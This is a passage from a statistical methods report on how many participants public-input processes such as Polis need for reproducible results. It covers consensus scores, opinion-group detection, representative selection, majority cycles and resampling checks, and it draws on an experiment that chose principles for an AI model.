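Let $f$ be the number of statements per unit of score near the cut-off, and $\sigma$ the standard error of a statement's score. A statement whose true score is $x$ above the cut-off passes with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It passes in the first run and fails in the second with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)\,[1-\Phi(x/\sigma)]$. Adding this up over statements at every distance from the cut-off, on both sides, gives

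$$f\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)\right]dx = \frac{f\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

Roughly $f\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ statements pass in the first run and fail in the second, and by symmetry about as many do the reverse.

Suppose that true support for the 250 statements runs in even steps from 40% to 95%, and the cut-off is 70% agreement. There are then about 4.5 statements per percentage point, and about 114 lie above the cut-off. With 120 votes on each, the standard error near the cut-off is 4.2 points, so the number of statements swapped is

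$$\frac{4.5 \times 4.2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 11.$$

With the 1,000 participants of the running example, about 103 of the 114 statements selected in one run would be selected again in the next, an overlap of about 90%. That may be good enough for many purposes. Halving the number of statements that change between runs takes four times as many participants. For only one statement to be replaced, the organizers would need about 13,800 votes per statement, or 115,000 participants.

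If the same 1,000 people voted on 500 statements spread over the same range, twice as many statements would fall near the cut-off, and each statement would get half as many votes. Each run would then include about 30 statements, out of 227, that the other did not, and the overlap would fall to 87%.

Real scores are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Gelauff finds that 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. This pushes scores into the upper part of the range, where organizers looking for consensus put their cut-off. In the earlier example, 40 statements were within three points of the cut-off. If scores were just as crowded beyond those three points, about 16 statements would pass only in the first run and about 16 others only in the second.

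### Comparing alternative lists

None of these figures accounts for the fact that other participants would have written a different list of statements. The only direct way to find out how much the list matters is to run the process with several lists.

The organizers would recruit one pool of participants and assign each person to a list at random. If they recruited separately for each list, a difference in the results might come from differences in who answered. Having everyone vote on every list in turn would also work poorly, because people would reach the later lists tired and with opinions they had formed on the earlier ones. Each list therefore needs its own arm, a separate group of participants large enough to give a precise result on its own. Dividing the running example's 1,000 people among four lists of 250 statements each would leave 30 votes per statement and a standard error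 of 7.3 points at 80% support.

Different lists contain different statements, so the organizers also need a way to compare results across lists. They could match the selected ideas by meaning, which requires judgment, or include a few identical statements in every list and test whether support for them depends on the other statements. With three lists, about 1,550 people in each arm have to vote on a shared statement with 80% support for it to pass the five-point test in all three pairs with 80% power. If the server assigns statements at random, that takes 12,900 participants per arm, or 38,700 in total. If it shows the shared statement to everyone, 1,550 per arm are enough for that statement, but not for the rest of the list.

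Three lists are also a small sample of the lists that people might have written. If support for an idea varies from list to list with a standard deviation of four points, the average over three lists has a standard error of 2.3 points even with unlimited participants, and only more lists can reduce it.

### Choosing a representative set from incomplete votes

Selecting the statements with the highest individual scores can leave out a large part of the public. Halpern and colleagues give the example of participants who split 51% to 49%, with each side agreeing on its own set of statements. A list of the most popular statements then contains only those supported by the 51%.

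To prevent this, Halpern and colleagues use a condition called *justified representation*. If the organizers select $k$ statements, then in any group of at least $1/k$ of the voters who all agree with the same statement, at least one member must agree with a selected statement. With ten selected statements, the condition covers any such group that makes up at least a tenth of the voters. A stronger version requires that if a group makes up at least $\ell/k$ of the voters and its members all agree with the same $\ell$ statements, at least one member must agree with at least $\ell$ of the selected statements.

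Whether a set meets this condition depends on which statements the same people agree with, which the total for each statement doesn't show. Suppose half the public agrees only with statement A, while the other half agrees with both B and C, so all three have 50% support. If the organizers can select two statements, they have to include A, or half the public will agree with neither. But they can't tell A from B and C until they ask the same people about at least two of the three.

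Halpern and colleagues use this example to show how much a fixed question plan would require, where organizers decide before the first vote which statements each participant will see. They give the organizers an unrealistic advantage by assuming that each set of questions reveals how the entire population would answer it. Since nobody knows in advance which three of the $m$ statements form such a pattern, the plan has to cover a large share of all pairs, and the number of question sets grows at least with $m^2$. From $k=6$ on, they find cases where all the pairs look alike too, so the plan has to cover triples and the requirement grows with $m^3$. In the running example, fewer than two people on average would have voted on all three statements in any given triple.

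A computer search for more elaborate cases raised the exponent to 11, for selections of 72 statements or more. At that rate, doubling the length of the list multiplies the number of participants needed by more than 2,000. These results describe worst cases and how the number grows on long lists, so they don't give the number of participants needed for a list of 250 statements.

*Diverse Committees* finds a similar obstacle when the aim is to select statements so that as many people as possible agree with at least one. To get arbitrarily close to the best guarantee that a standard method achieves with complete information, a fixed plan needs a number of single votes that grows with $m^2$, the square of the number of statements. On Polis, the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of participants, so the votes needed grow as fast as they would if everyone voted on every statement.

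Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem by letting earlier votes determine what later participants see. Their algorithm gives each possible selection a score. A participant contributes 1 point for the first selected statement they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the score is the average over participants. A statement therefore adds most when it appeals to people who have little or nothing in the selection so far. The algorithm works as follows:

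1. Start with any $k$ statements as a provisional selection.
2. Show each new participant all $k$ of them, together with some of the remaining statements. With 30 votes per person and $k=10$, there is room for 20 others, so 12 batches of participants can cover the other 240.
3. Use the votes to estimate how much each unselected statement would add to the score, and take the one that would add the most.
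4. If even this statement would add less than about $1/k$, stop.
5. Otherwise, swap it for the selected statement whose replacement raises the score most, and return to step 2 with new participants.

The stopping point in step 4 ensures representation. If at least $1/k$ of the voters agreed with the same statement but with nothing in the selection, each of them would contribute a full point for that statement. Adding it would raise the score by at least $1/k$, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

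The number of participants this guarantee requires grows at most in proportion to $m\,k^6 \log k \log m$. This growth is nearly proportional to the length of the list, $m$, much as in the calculation with 30 votes per person, and is far slower than under a fixed plan. The full formula is useless for planning, though, because selecting 10 statements from 250 with 30 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure would require around 400 billion participants. Protecting only groups at least twice as large lowers this to somewhat over 220 million. The proof also requires each person to vote on more statements than the organizers will select, so it does not cover selecting 95 principles with 30 votes per person.

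In practice, far fewer people seem to be enough. Halpern and colleagues built a version that needs fewer votes. It reuses earlier votes, shows promising statements more often and makes a swap as soon as the evidence supports it. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, assuming 20 votes per person and selecting 5, 7 or 10 statements. In 83% of cases, the selection passed a check sufficient to establish the stronger version of representation. Picking the most popular statements passed in only 62% of cases, even with everyone's votes on every statement.

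They also combined votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics, for a total of 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When they picked the ten most popular comments, about a quarter of the voters approved of at most one of them. The representative method reduced that share to under a tenth when it had every voter's vote on every comment. The version that uses fewer votes came close to the same pattern of approval with 20 votes per person.

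Participants in these tests had not voted on most of the comments, so the researchers filled the gaps with a statistical model's predictions, which may be more regular than real opinions. But they also made the task harder by removing comments that more than 60% of participants approved of, since a few comments that nearly everyone likes make representation easy.

To use the method, organizers need control over which statements the server shows. They also need a deadline for new statements, because the guarantee covers a late one only if enough people remain to vote on it. A second run may not choose the same statements, because the algorithm starts from an arbitrary selection and several quite different sets can represent the same public. Halpern and colleagues measured how well each selection represented the voters, not how much repeated selections overlapped. A stable result for this method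 would therefore have to mean that a second run also produces a representative set, even if few of the statements are the same.

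## How disagreement and opinion groups raise the number of participants

Disagreement complicates the choice of a representative set and also makes scores and rankings harder to reproduce. How much harder depends on the form of the disagreement. The public may split evenly on a statement, groups may vote differently, or majority preferences may form a cycle, in which every statement loses to another.

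Of these, an even split requires the fewest additional participants. An evenly split statement needs 56% more votes than one with 80% support for the same precision. The reasons for the split don't matter if the organizers report only the overall share. At 50% support, the standard error is the same whether everyone is torn or half the public agrees 90% of the time and the other half 10%.

The difference matters when the organizers score each group separately. On Polis they can use *group-aware consensus*, which Small and colleagues define as the product of the agreement rates in all the opinion groups. With two equal groups, the statement on which everyone is torn scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the one that divides the groups scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Huang and colleagues used this measure to choose principles for Anthropic's experimental model because it keeps a majority from imposing a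 statement that a minority rejects. The product also has a larger sampling error than the plain share of participants who agree.

### The error of group-aware consensus

Let $p_g$ be the agreement rate in group $g$ and $n_g$ the number of votes from that group on the statement. The score is

$$C = \prod_g p_g.$$

When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add up. The squared relative error of one group's rate is its variance, $p_g(1-p_g)/n_g$, divided by $p_g^2$, so the standard error of the score is about

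$$SE(C) \approx C\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{1-p_g}{p_g\,n_g}}.$$

Suppose that the participants in the running example fall into two groups of 65% and 35%, close to the split in Anthropic's process. Of the 120 votes on a statement, about 78 come from the larger group and 42 from the smaller. If 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller agree, the score is 0.72 and its standard error is

$$0.72\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9 \times 78}+\frac{0.2}{0.8 \times 42}} \approx 0.062.$$

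The 95% interval is therefore about 0.72 ± 0.12. The second term under the root is four times the first, so the smaller group accounts for about 80% of the variance. By comparison, the overall share of agreement is 86.5%, plus or minus six points.

The organizers would need about 3,150 votes per statement, or 26,000 participants per run, to show with 80% power that the product of the two groups' shares stays within 0.05 from one run to the next. The overall share needs only 800 votes per statement and 6,700 participants for a tolerance of five points. The same tolerance is somewhat stricter for the product, because a five-point fall in both groups lowers it by about 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.08, the product needs about 1,230 votes per statement and 10,200 participants, about 50% more than the overall share.

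Polis also adjusts each group's rate before multiplying. If $n$ people in a group voted on a statement and $a$ of them agreed, the program uses $(1+a)/(2+n)$ instead of $a/n$. This keeps a group with one or two votes from producing a rate of 0% or 100%, but it pulls every estimate toward one half, most strongly in small groups. In the example, it lowers the average score from 0.72 to 0.70. A smaller run will therefore tend to give popular statements lower scores than a larger one, even if opinion is the same.

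### Groups too small to measure

A group that makes up 5% of the public has 50 members among 1,000 participants and supplies an average of six votes per statement. If 80% of the group agrees with a statement, the standard error of its rate is 16 points. Suppose the participants divide into groups of 60%, 35% and 5%, with agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 80%. The score is 0.58, with an interval of roughly ±0.25, and the smallest group causes about 85% of the variance. (The formula is only a rough guide with so few votes.)

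The adjustment toward one half is large with so few voters. When all six agree, the group's rate counts as 0.875. When nobody in the group has voted on a statement, the rate counts as 0.5, so the statement misses any cut-off above 0.5, however popular it is with everyone else. With random assignment, about 13 of the 250 statements would receive two votes or fewer from the group, and some of them could miss the cut-off because so few group members happened to see them.

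To get 100 votes on each statement from a group that makes up 5% of participants, the organizers need 2,000 votes per statement, or about 17,000 participants. Even then, the group's agreement rate has a standard error of four percentage points when 80% agree. Ignoring the group would save money, but the product would no longer protect that group.

### How Polis forms opinion groups

These calculations assume that the organizers know which group each person belongs to. Polis has to work it out from the same votes it later uses to score the statements. According to Small and colleagues, the program proceeds as follows:

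1. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It fills each empty cell in the table with the average of the votes on that statement.
3. It projects the participants onto a flat map with principal component analysis, which finds the two dimensions that preserve as much of the variation in the votes as possible.
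4. It moves people outward to make up for missing votes, since a row made mostly of averages lies near the center. The factor is the square root of the number of statements divided by the number the person voted on, or about 2.9 in the running example.
5. It divides the map into two, three, four and five groups with *k-means*, a procedure that places a center in each group and minimizes the squared distances from people to their nearest center.
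6. It keeps the number of groups with the best *silhouette score*, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next. To stop the display from flickering, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before it replaces the old one.

In the running example, 88% of the cells that go into this procedure hold averages instead of votes. Grossi (2026) writes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that filling gaps this way may be considered crude, and that it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means can put some people in a group whose center is far from their own views. Other clustering methods aim to treat individuals more fairly, but they would produce different groups and therefore different scores.

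Small and colleagues warn that the correction in step 4 may push people too far outward early on, because the routing shows them the most revealing statements first. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if participants had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, the bug nearly switched the correction off.

### Why the number of groups matters

Each additional group multiplies the score by another number below one. The following figures are for a statement that 90% of every group supports, with 120 votes spread over groups of equal size:

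| Groups | Score | 95% interval | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | ±0.10 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | ±0.13 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | ±0.16 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.59 | ±0.18 | 94% |

The statement is equally popular in each case, but its score is above a cut-off of 0.72 with three groups and below it with four. The adjustment toward one half lowers the average score more when there are more groups, to about 0.79 with two groups and 0.50 with five, because each of the five groups has only 24 votes.

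With $k$ equal groups, each group has $n/k$ votes, so the relative error of the score also grows in proportion to $k$. Five groups therefore need 6.25 times as many votes as two groups for the same relative precision.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus by a statement's lowest approval share in any group. A statement with 90% support in every group has a true score of 0.90 however many groups there are. In a sample, though, the lowest share tends to be below 0.90 because support varies by chance between groups. With 120 votes, it averages about 0.88 with two groups and 0.83 with five. This drop matters more if the organizers use a fixed cut-off than if they select the top 100 statements, because a drop shared by all statements doesn't change their order. The order can still change if dividing a group in two reveals a minority that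 dislikes a statement.

### What the Polis recount found

The recount by Gelauff, described earlier, found a different number of groups than Polis did in 42 of 112 consultations, with more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. It found five groups in twelve consultations, while Polis had reported five in only three. Based on the figures in the table, going from two groups to five would lower a score of 0.81 to 0.59, even with the same votes.

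The likely reason is that Polis builds each grouping on the previous one, so the final grouping depends on the order of events. The program's random starting point seems to matter little. In a separate check on 180 conversations, Gelauff repeated the calculation with six different starting points and got identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

Both counts come from the same people's votes, so the recount doesn't show how often a second sample of participants would produce a different number of groups. That rate could be higher or lower than the 42 in 112 found here. Even where the counts match, the groups may not contain the same people. Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from the published data, because the files contain only the program's final state, not the steps that led to it.

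The recount also cannot show that groups exist. Polis does not test for a single group, so it will normally divide a public that has no distinct groups into at least two. If opinions form a single bell-shaped cloud on the map, cutting it through the middle produces two halves whose average positions are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The halves will appear to disagree on the statements that shaped the map, even though most people are near the dividing line.

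### How many people it takes to find real groups

To test whether a program can detect groups, researchers simulate data with known groups and see how often the program finds them. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, varied the number of people and the separation between groups, meaning the distance between their centers in standard deviations of the spread within each group. They counted a detection when the silhouette score reached 0.5. For two equal groups and k-means, the share of simulations with a detection was:

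| People in total | Separation 2 | Separation 3 | Separation 4 | Separation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 58% | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 40 | 3% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| 80 | 0% | 22% | 98% | 100% |
| 160 | 0% | 22% | 100% | 100% |

When groups have a separation of four, a few dozen people are enough to detect them. At three, adding people makes detection less likely, because the typical silhouette score for such groups is just below 0.5 and small samples exceed 0.5 more often by chance. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people per expected group and advise against cluster analysis unless researchers expect a large separation. A group containing 10% of the people was harder to find and needed a separation of about five. A "fuzzy" method, which lets people belong partly to several groups, detected groups of equal size at a separation of three.

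A thousand participants are therefore plenty if the groups are far enough apart, so the organizers need to know what determines the distance. Dalmaijer (2023), in *Tutorial*, gives the formula for $p$ measurements per person:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\delta_i^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the separation and $\delta_i$ the difference between the groups on measurement $i$, in standard deviations. Small differences add up, but only over things that were measured. In the running example, each person supplies 30 votes, so reaching a separation of four requires a typical difference of

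$$\delta = \frac{4}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.73.$$

On a statement that divides the public evenly, this means that about 67% of one group and 33% of the other agree. If everyone voted on all 250 statements, a split of 56% to 44% would be enough. Groups that agree at rates of 90% and 80% on every statement, like those in the earlier example, would have a separation of only about 1.5 after 30 votes. Adding participants would not help much, because each person's position would stay just as uncertain.

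Dalmaijer also simulated effects of different sizes. When differences were as large as those published in psychology, k-means needed 36 measurements per person and 30 people per group for 90% power. Published differences tend to be exaggerated, and Dalmaijer considers it safer to assume an average difference half as large. K-means then needed either 144 measurements per person and 100 people per group, or 225 measurements and 30 people. Few participants in a public-input process cast that many votes.

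These simulations used continuous measurements with no missing values, so their results don't apply exactly to votes. Sparse yes-or-no data probably make groups harder to detect. The detection rule also differs from the one in Polis, which compares silhouette scores but doesn't require any to reach 0.5.

In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) simulated a survey in which 100 people, in two groups of 50, answered seven questions on a seven-point scale. Three algorithms put people in the right groups when the groups' average answers were far apart and answers within each group varied little. All three did worse as the groups' answers overlapped more, and adding questions improved the results.

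Dinkelberg and colleagues applied two of the methods to real survey data on attitudes to science and health. The methods put 98.5% of people in matching groups in Singapore, but only 54% in Cameroon. Two unrelated ways of dividing people into groups of the same sizes would agree for about 59% of them, so the Cameroonian groups may have been a product of the method.

Errors in assigning people to groups also distort the scores. Suppose two groups make up 65% and 35% of participants, and 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group agree with a statement. Its true score is 0.29. If the program puts 10% of each group in the other one, the mixing of opinions raises the score to 0.38 and makes the statement look less divisive than it is. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

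Finding a small group takes far fewer people than measuring its opinions. Under Dalmaijer's rule of 30 members per group, finding a well-separated group that makes up 10% of participants takes 300 participants. In the running example, getting 100 votes from that group on every statement takes about 8,300 participants.

In a second run, organizers can reduce this instability by fixing the number of groups in advance or by assigning new participants to the groups found in the first run. A change in scores would then reflect a change in votes rather than a new way of dividing people. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show whether the original groups were real.

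### Participants from several countries

Countries are groups that the organizers know before the vote. A process meant to represent people in many countries also needs a larger sample because countries differ in population and people in the same country tend to answer alike.

Suppose the organizers recruit 50 people in each of 20 countries. Equal numbers give people in small countries too much influence on the average, so the organizers multiply each person's answer by a weight, $w$, in proportion to how many people they stand for. The *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision, is then approximately

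$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

If one country has 30% of the combined population and the other 19 have equal shares of the rest, the 1,000 people count as about 430. Most of the loss comes from having only 50 people represent 30% of the population. Recruiting in proportion to population would avoid this loss but leave only about 37 people from each smaller country.

The similarity of people within a country matters if the 20 countries stand for a wider world. The organizers then have a sample of countries as well as a sample of people, and another run might draw different countries. With $b$ people answering in each country, the *design effect*, the factor by which this increases the variance, is

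$$1+(b-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between countries. A value of 0.05 sounds small, but at 80% average support it means that national levels of support typically differ from the average by about nine points. With equal weights and 50 people per country, the design effect is $1+49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$. The 1,000 people count as about 290.

That figure applies when all 1,000 people answer the same question. In the running example, a statement gets only six votes per country, so the design effect is 1.25 and the 120 votes count as 96. Each vote is less redundant when there are fewer from the same country. Adding participants from the same countries can raise the effective sample size only toward a limit, the number of countries divided by $\rho$, which here is 20/0.05 = 400. The five-point equivalence test needs an effective 1,097 votes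 per run. With this much variation between countries, the organizers would need at least 55 countries in each run, however many people they surveyed in each country.

If the result is only meant to describe the 20 countries, a second run would return to the same ones. The differences between countries would then be part of the result, and the only sampling error would come from choosing people within each country. With equal weights, the 1,000 people would count as slightly more than 1,000, because the organizers fixed each country's share of the sample. The same data can therefore support a fairly precise claim about the 20 countries but a much weaker one about the world.

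Neither calculation gives precise results for individual countries. Six votes per statement from one country is as few as a 5% opinion group supplies. Treating countries as the groups in a group-aware score would not work well, because the score multiplies support across groups. A statement with 90% support in each of 20 countries would score only 0.12.

### When majorities form a cycle

More participants eventually settle a disagreement about how many people support a statement. They cannot settle a majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that people rank three statements about what an AI system should put first: A (protecting privacy), B (giving complete answers) and C (preventing harm). The public holds three different rankings:

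| Share of the public | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A | B | C |
| 33% | B | C | A |
| 32% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67% to 33%, because the people in the first and last rows prefer it. B beats C by 68% to 32%, and C beats A by 65% to 35%. The public as a whole therefore has no favorite, even though each person's preferences are consistent. Whichever statement the organizers choose, about two thirds of the public would prefer one of the others.

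A sample of 25 people would show this cycle in about 88% of runs, and a sample of 101 in about 99.9%. The lack of a winner is a stable result, because even with a million participants the organizers would know the three majorities almost exactly but still have no winner.

Adding another rule, such as choosing the statement with the narrowest worst defeat, can produce a winner. This rule selects A, which gets 35% of the vote in its worst defeat, against C, compared with 33% for B and 32% for C in theirs. Because A is only two points ahead of B on this measure, about 5,000 people would have to rank all three statements for A to win in 95% of runs. That is about fifty times as many as it takes to confirm the cycle.

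Agree and disagree votes cannot produce a cycle when everyone votes on every statement, because each statement gets a single score and scores can always be ranked. People's underlying preferences may still form a cycle, though. In the example, if everyone agrees only with their first choice, A leads with 35%. If they agree with their first two choices, B leads with 68%, ahead of A with 67%. The winner depends on how readily people agree, which could change with the wording of the instructions.

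Cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, are a bigger problem for platforms that ask for direct comparisons. All Our Ideas, which Small and colleagues contrast with Polis, shows participants pairs of statements and asks which they prefer. A list of 250 statements has 31,125 pairs, so 1,000 people making 30 comparisons each would provide about one comparison per pair. Getting 100 comparisons of every pair would take around 104,000 people. A smaller process can still rank the statements by combining comparisons across pairs, but it is unlikely to detect a particular cycle.

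How often cycles arise depends on the options and on the spread of opinion. The standard model in social choice theory, *impartial culture*, assumes that every possible ranking is equally common and that people choose theirs independently. With three options, two of the eight possible combinations of majorities are cycles, but the chance of a cycle is below 25% because the same people decide all three majorities. It is 5.6% with three voters and 8.8% with a very large number. More options make it harder for one to beat all the others. In a large population, the chance that none does is about 18% with four options, 25% with five, 49% with ten and 96% with 250.

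These figures are a poor forecast for real processes because they assume impartial culture, in which the public is evenly split on every pair of options and any majority in a sample arises by chance. If instead 5% of people share one ranking and everyone else answers at random, the shared favorite has 52.5% support against each rival, and with 10,000 complete rankings it would almost certainly beat all of them. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (2003), show that for large samples impartial culture is a worst case for majority cycles unless the population's own majorities already form one.

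The structure of the options can also rule out cycles. Suppose the statements differ only in how cautious an AI system should be, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their preferred level of caution in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median person's preferred option then wins a majority vote against any other option. People on one side of the median prefer that option to every option on the other side, and together with the median person they form a majority. Statements about privacy, honesty and harm can't be placed on a single scale, so this result doesn't rule out cycles in a list that mixes them.

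When organizers find a cycle, they therefore have to judge whether it exists among the public or only in the sample. If the majorities are close to 50%, a larger sample may well remove it. If they are closer to two thirds, as in the example, recruiting more people will confirm the cycle, and the organizers need a rule for choosing among the statements or a reason to keep all of them.

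## Testing stability on pilot data, by resampling and by repeating the process

The formulas in the earlier sections require numbers that organizers seldom have before the first vote, such as how closely the statements cluster around the cut-off and how much opinion groups differ. A pilot can provide rough values. Organizers can then use simulations to estimate how often two full-size processes would give the same result, even when the selection rule is too complicated for a formula.

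### From a pilot to a number of participants

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a pilot with the recruitment source, statements and routing planned for the full process.
2. Use its votes to estimate how far statements lie from the cut-off, how much opinion groups differ, and how unevenly people vote.
3. Simulate pairs of full processes at several sizes.
4. Choose the smallest size at which enough pairs meet the stability claim. "Enough" is the desired power, such as 80%.
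5. Run the real process and check its data against the assumptions.

In outline, the simulation looks like this:

```
for N in [500, 1000, 1500, 2000]:
    successes = 0
    repeat 1000 times:
        public = draw_possible_public(pilot)
        first  = run_process(public, N)
        second = run_process(public, N)
        if share of first that is also in second >= 0.90:
            successes = successes + 1
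    print N, successes / 1000

run_process(public, N):
    people = draw N people from public
    votes  = show statements by the platform's routing, record votes
    groups = form opinion groups from votes
    scores = score every statement, using votes and groups
    return all statements with a score at or above the cut-off
```

For the running example, with true support again spread evenly from 40% to 95% and a cut-off of 70% agreement, the simulation would print roughly these figures:

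| Participants per run | Votes per statement | Pairs with at least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 60% |
| 1,500 | 180 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 240 | 95% |

With 1,000 participants, the average overlap is just above 90%, but four pairs in ten fall below 90%. Organizers who want 80% power would choose 1,500 participants. A thousand simulated pairs are enough, because they give a power of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

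The line that draws a possible public is needed because the pilot's scores are inaccurate. A pilot with 200 participants collects only 24 votes on each of the 250 statements, so a score near the cut-off has a standard error of more than nine points. If 40 statements had true scores within three points of the cut-off, only about ten of them would also score in that range in the pilot. Sampling error would move other statements into the range, but a simulation that treated the pilot's scores as true could still easily miss how many statements are near the cut-off and recommend too few participants. The organizers should instead estimate how widely true support varies after subtracting sampling error, and draw a new set of plausible true scores for each simulated pair.

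When the real process closes, the organizers compare the votes per statement, the group sizes and the number of statements near the cut-off with what they assumed. They should not keep recruiting until the result looks stable, because an unstable result will sometimes look stable by chance.

### Redrawing whole participants

The organizers can also use the final data to check how much the result depends on who took part. They draw 1,000 people at random with replacement from the 1,000 participants, so some people appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. They rerun the analysis on this sample, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and record how often each statement is selected.

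Resampling should draw whole participants, each with all their votes, rather than single votes. This makes almost no difference to the score of a single statement, because nobody votes on it twice, but it matters for any result that combines statements. Suppose average agreement is 70%, but some people agree more readily than others, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people. Redrawing the 30,000 votes one at a time would give the average a standard error of 0.26 points. Redrawing people gives 0.54 points, which is the right figure because a second run would have different people as well as different votes. Redrawing single votes also breaks up the voting patterns that the program uses to form opinion groups.

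Organizers have to rerun every step after the vote on each resample, including sorting participants into opinion groups. Keeping the original groups leaves out the instability that grouping adds. On Polis this requires a separate analysis, because nobody can reproduce the platform's own groups from the exported votes. Gelauff advises organizers to re-analyze their data after voting closes anyway, and mentions Red Dwarf, a Python version of the Polis calculation that two related platforms already use. Drawing participants with replacement can include copies of the same person, which land on the same point of the opinion map and can make groups look tighter than they are. Drawing half the participants without replacement avoids the copies, but leaves each statement with about half as many votes.

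No one can merge and reword statements by hand for thousands of resamples. The organizers can either keep those decisions fixed across resamples and report that they did, or give the results of a few resamples to separate teams and compare what the teams write.

### Selection frequencies of 99%, 70% and 52%

Suppose that the rule selects statements with at least 70% agreement and that three statements give the following results:

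| Statement | Agreements | Share | Selected in redraws | Chance of selection in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 120 | 79% | 99% | 95% |
| B | 85 of 118 | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| C | 82 of 117 | 70% | 52% | 51% |

All three pass the cut-off, so a published list would present them as equals, even though only A is well supported. More redraws would not strengthen the case for C, because they would only make the estimate of its frequency, 52%, more precise.

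The last column is lower because the redraws reflect the sampling error of one run, whereas two real runs each have their own. The typical distance between their scores is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If $f$ is the selection frequency and the organizers know nothing else about the statement, its chance of selection in a second run from the same public is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

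A statement selected in 95% of resamples therefore has only an 88% chance of being selected if the process is repeated. For a 95% chance, it must be selected in 99% of resamples. With 120 votes on each statement and support spread evenly as before, nearly 90 of the 250 statements would be selected in between 1% and 99% of resamples.

If B's true support is 72%, putting it above the cut-off in 95% of runs would take about 1,360 votes per statement, or 11,400 participants. C may be so close to 70% that no affordable number of participants would be enough. Publishing the frequency beside each principle costs nothing and lets readers see which ones another sample might have left out.

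### Split halves and a genuine second run

Another common check is to divide the participants at random into two halves and compare the results. In the running example, each half has 500 people and 60 votes per statement, so the gap between the halves has a standard error of 7.3 points at 80% support, compared with 5.2 for two full runs. In this respect, the test understates the stability of a full run. The organizers can use the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, to estimate the correlation between two full runs from the correlation $r$ between the halves' scores. With support spread evenly from 40% to 95%, the halves would correlate at about 0.89 and two full runs at 0.94. Even at 0.94, about 11 of the 114 selected statements would change from one run to the next, so a high correlation is weak evidence for a stable selection.

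In other respects the test is too lenient, because both halves come from the same recruitment source in the same week and vote on the same statements in the same wording. Redrawing participants has the same weakness. Only a second run, with new recruitment and preferably a new round of submitted statements, can show how much these shared conditions affect the result.

Researchers rarely repeat the whole process, even when doing so costs little. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) examined nine datasets of human labels for which researchers had repeated the collection up to five times. In five of the datasets, 15 people per video judged which concepts were relevant to a news broadcast, in three runs at least three months apart. Individuals agreed poorly, with scores between 0.25 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the combined relevance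 scores from any two runs had a rank correlation of at least 0.85. This is encouraging for public input, where people also disagree, though the same workers could take part in more than one run and the concepts stayed the same.

Changing the source of participants had a larger effect. When people from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur, Budapest and an international pool labeled emotions in videos of faces, the results correlated poorly between pools. Each pool supplied only two people per video, so sampling error probably explains part of this. In another task, five groups of workers sorted the same 20 product reviews into three categories at weekly intervals. Inel and colleagues estimated that the measure of agreement would need around 90 workers per review to stabilize, far more than such projects normally use.

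### Where resampling misleads

Resampling cannot add the opinions of people missing from the pilot. A group that makes up 1% of the public has a 13% chance of having no members in a pilot of 200. If the pilot includes nobody from some group, that group could still be as large as 1.5% of the public, or more than 130 people in a process with 9,100 participants. When a few members do take part, the simulation copies their opinions as though they represented the whole group. Organizers who care about a particular minority have to recruit extra members of it for the pilot or assume a range of opinions for the group.

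The people who answer first may also differ from those who come later. Gelauff found that 26% of the responses in the German movement Aufstehen's Polis conversation came in the first 24 hours. A pilot that closes after a day would miss any change in the results once less eager people arrive.

When routing depends on earlier votes, participants are also no longer independent, because each person's votes influence which statements later participants see. Resampling participants misses this effect because it keeps the statements each person saw. In a second run, different early votes would send people to different statements.

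This kind of routing can also bias the scores. As an exaggerated example, suppose a statement has 80% support, and the server collects ten votes, then 90 more only if at least eight of the ten were agreements. A statement whose first votes happen to be low keeps its low score, while the additional votes bring a high score back toward 80%. The average score over many runs is about 76%, and resampling the final votes would not reveal the error.

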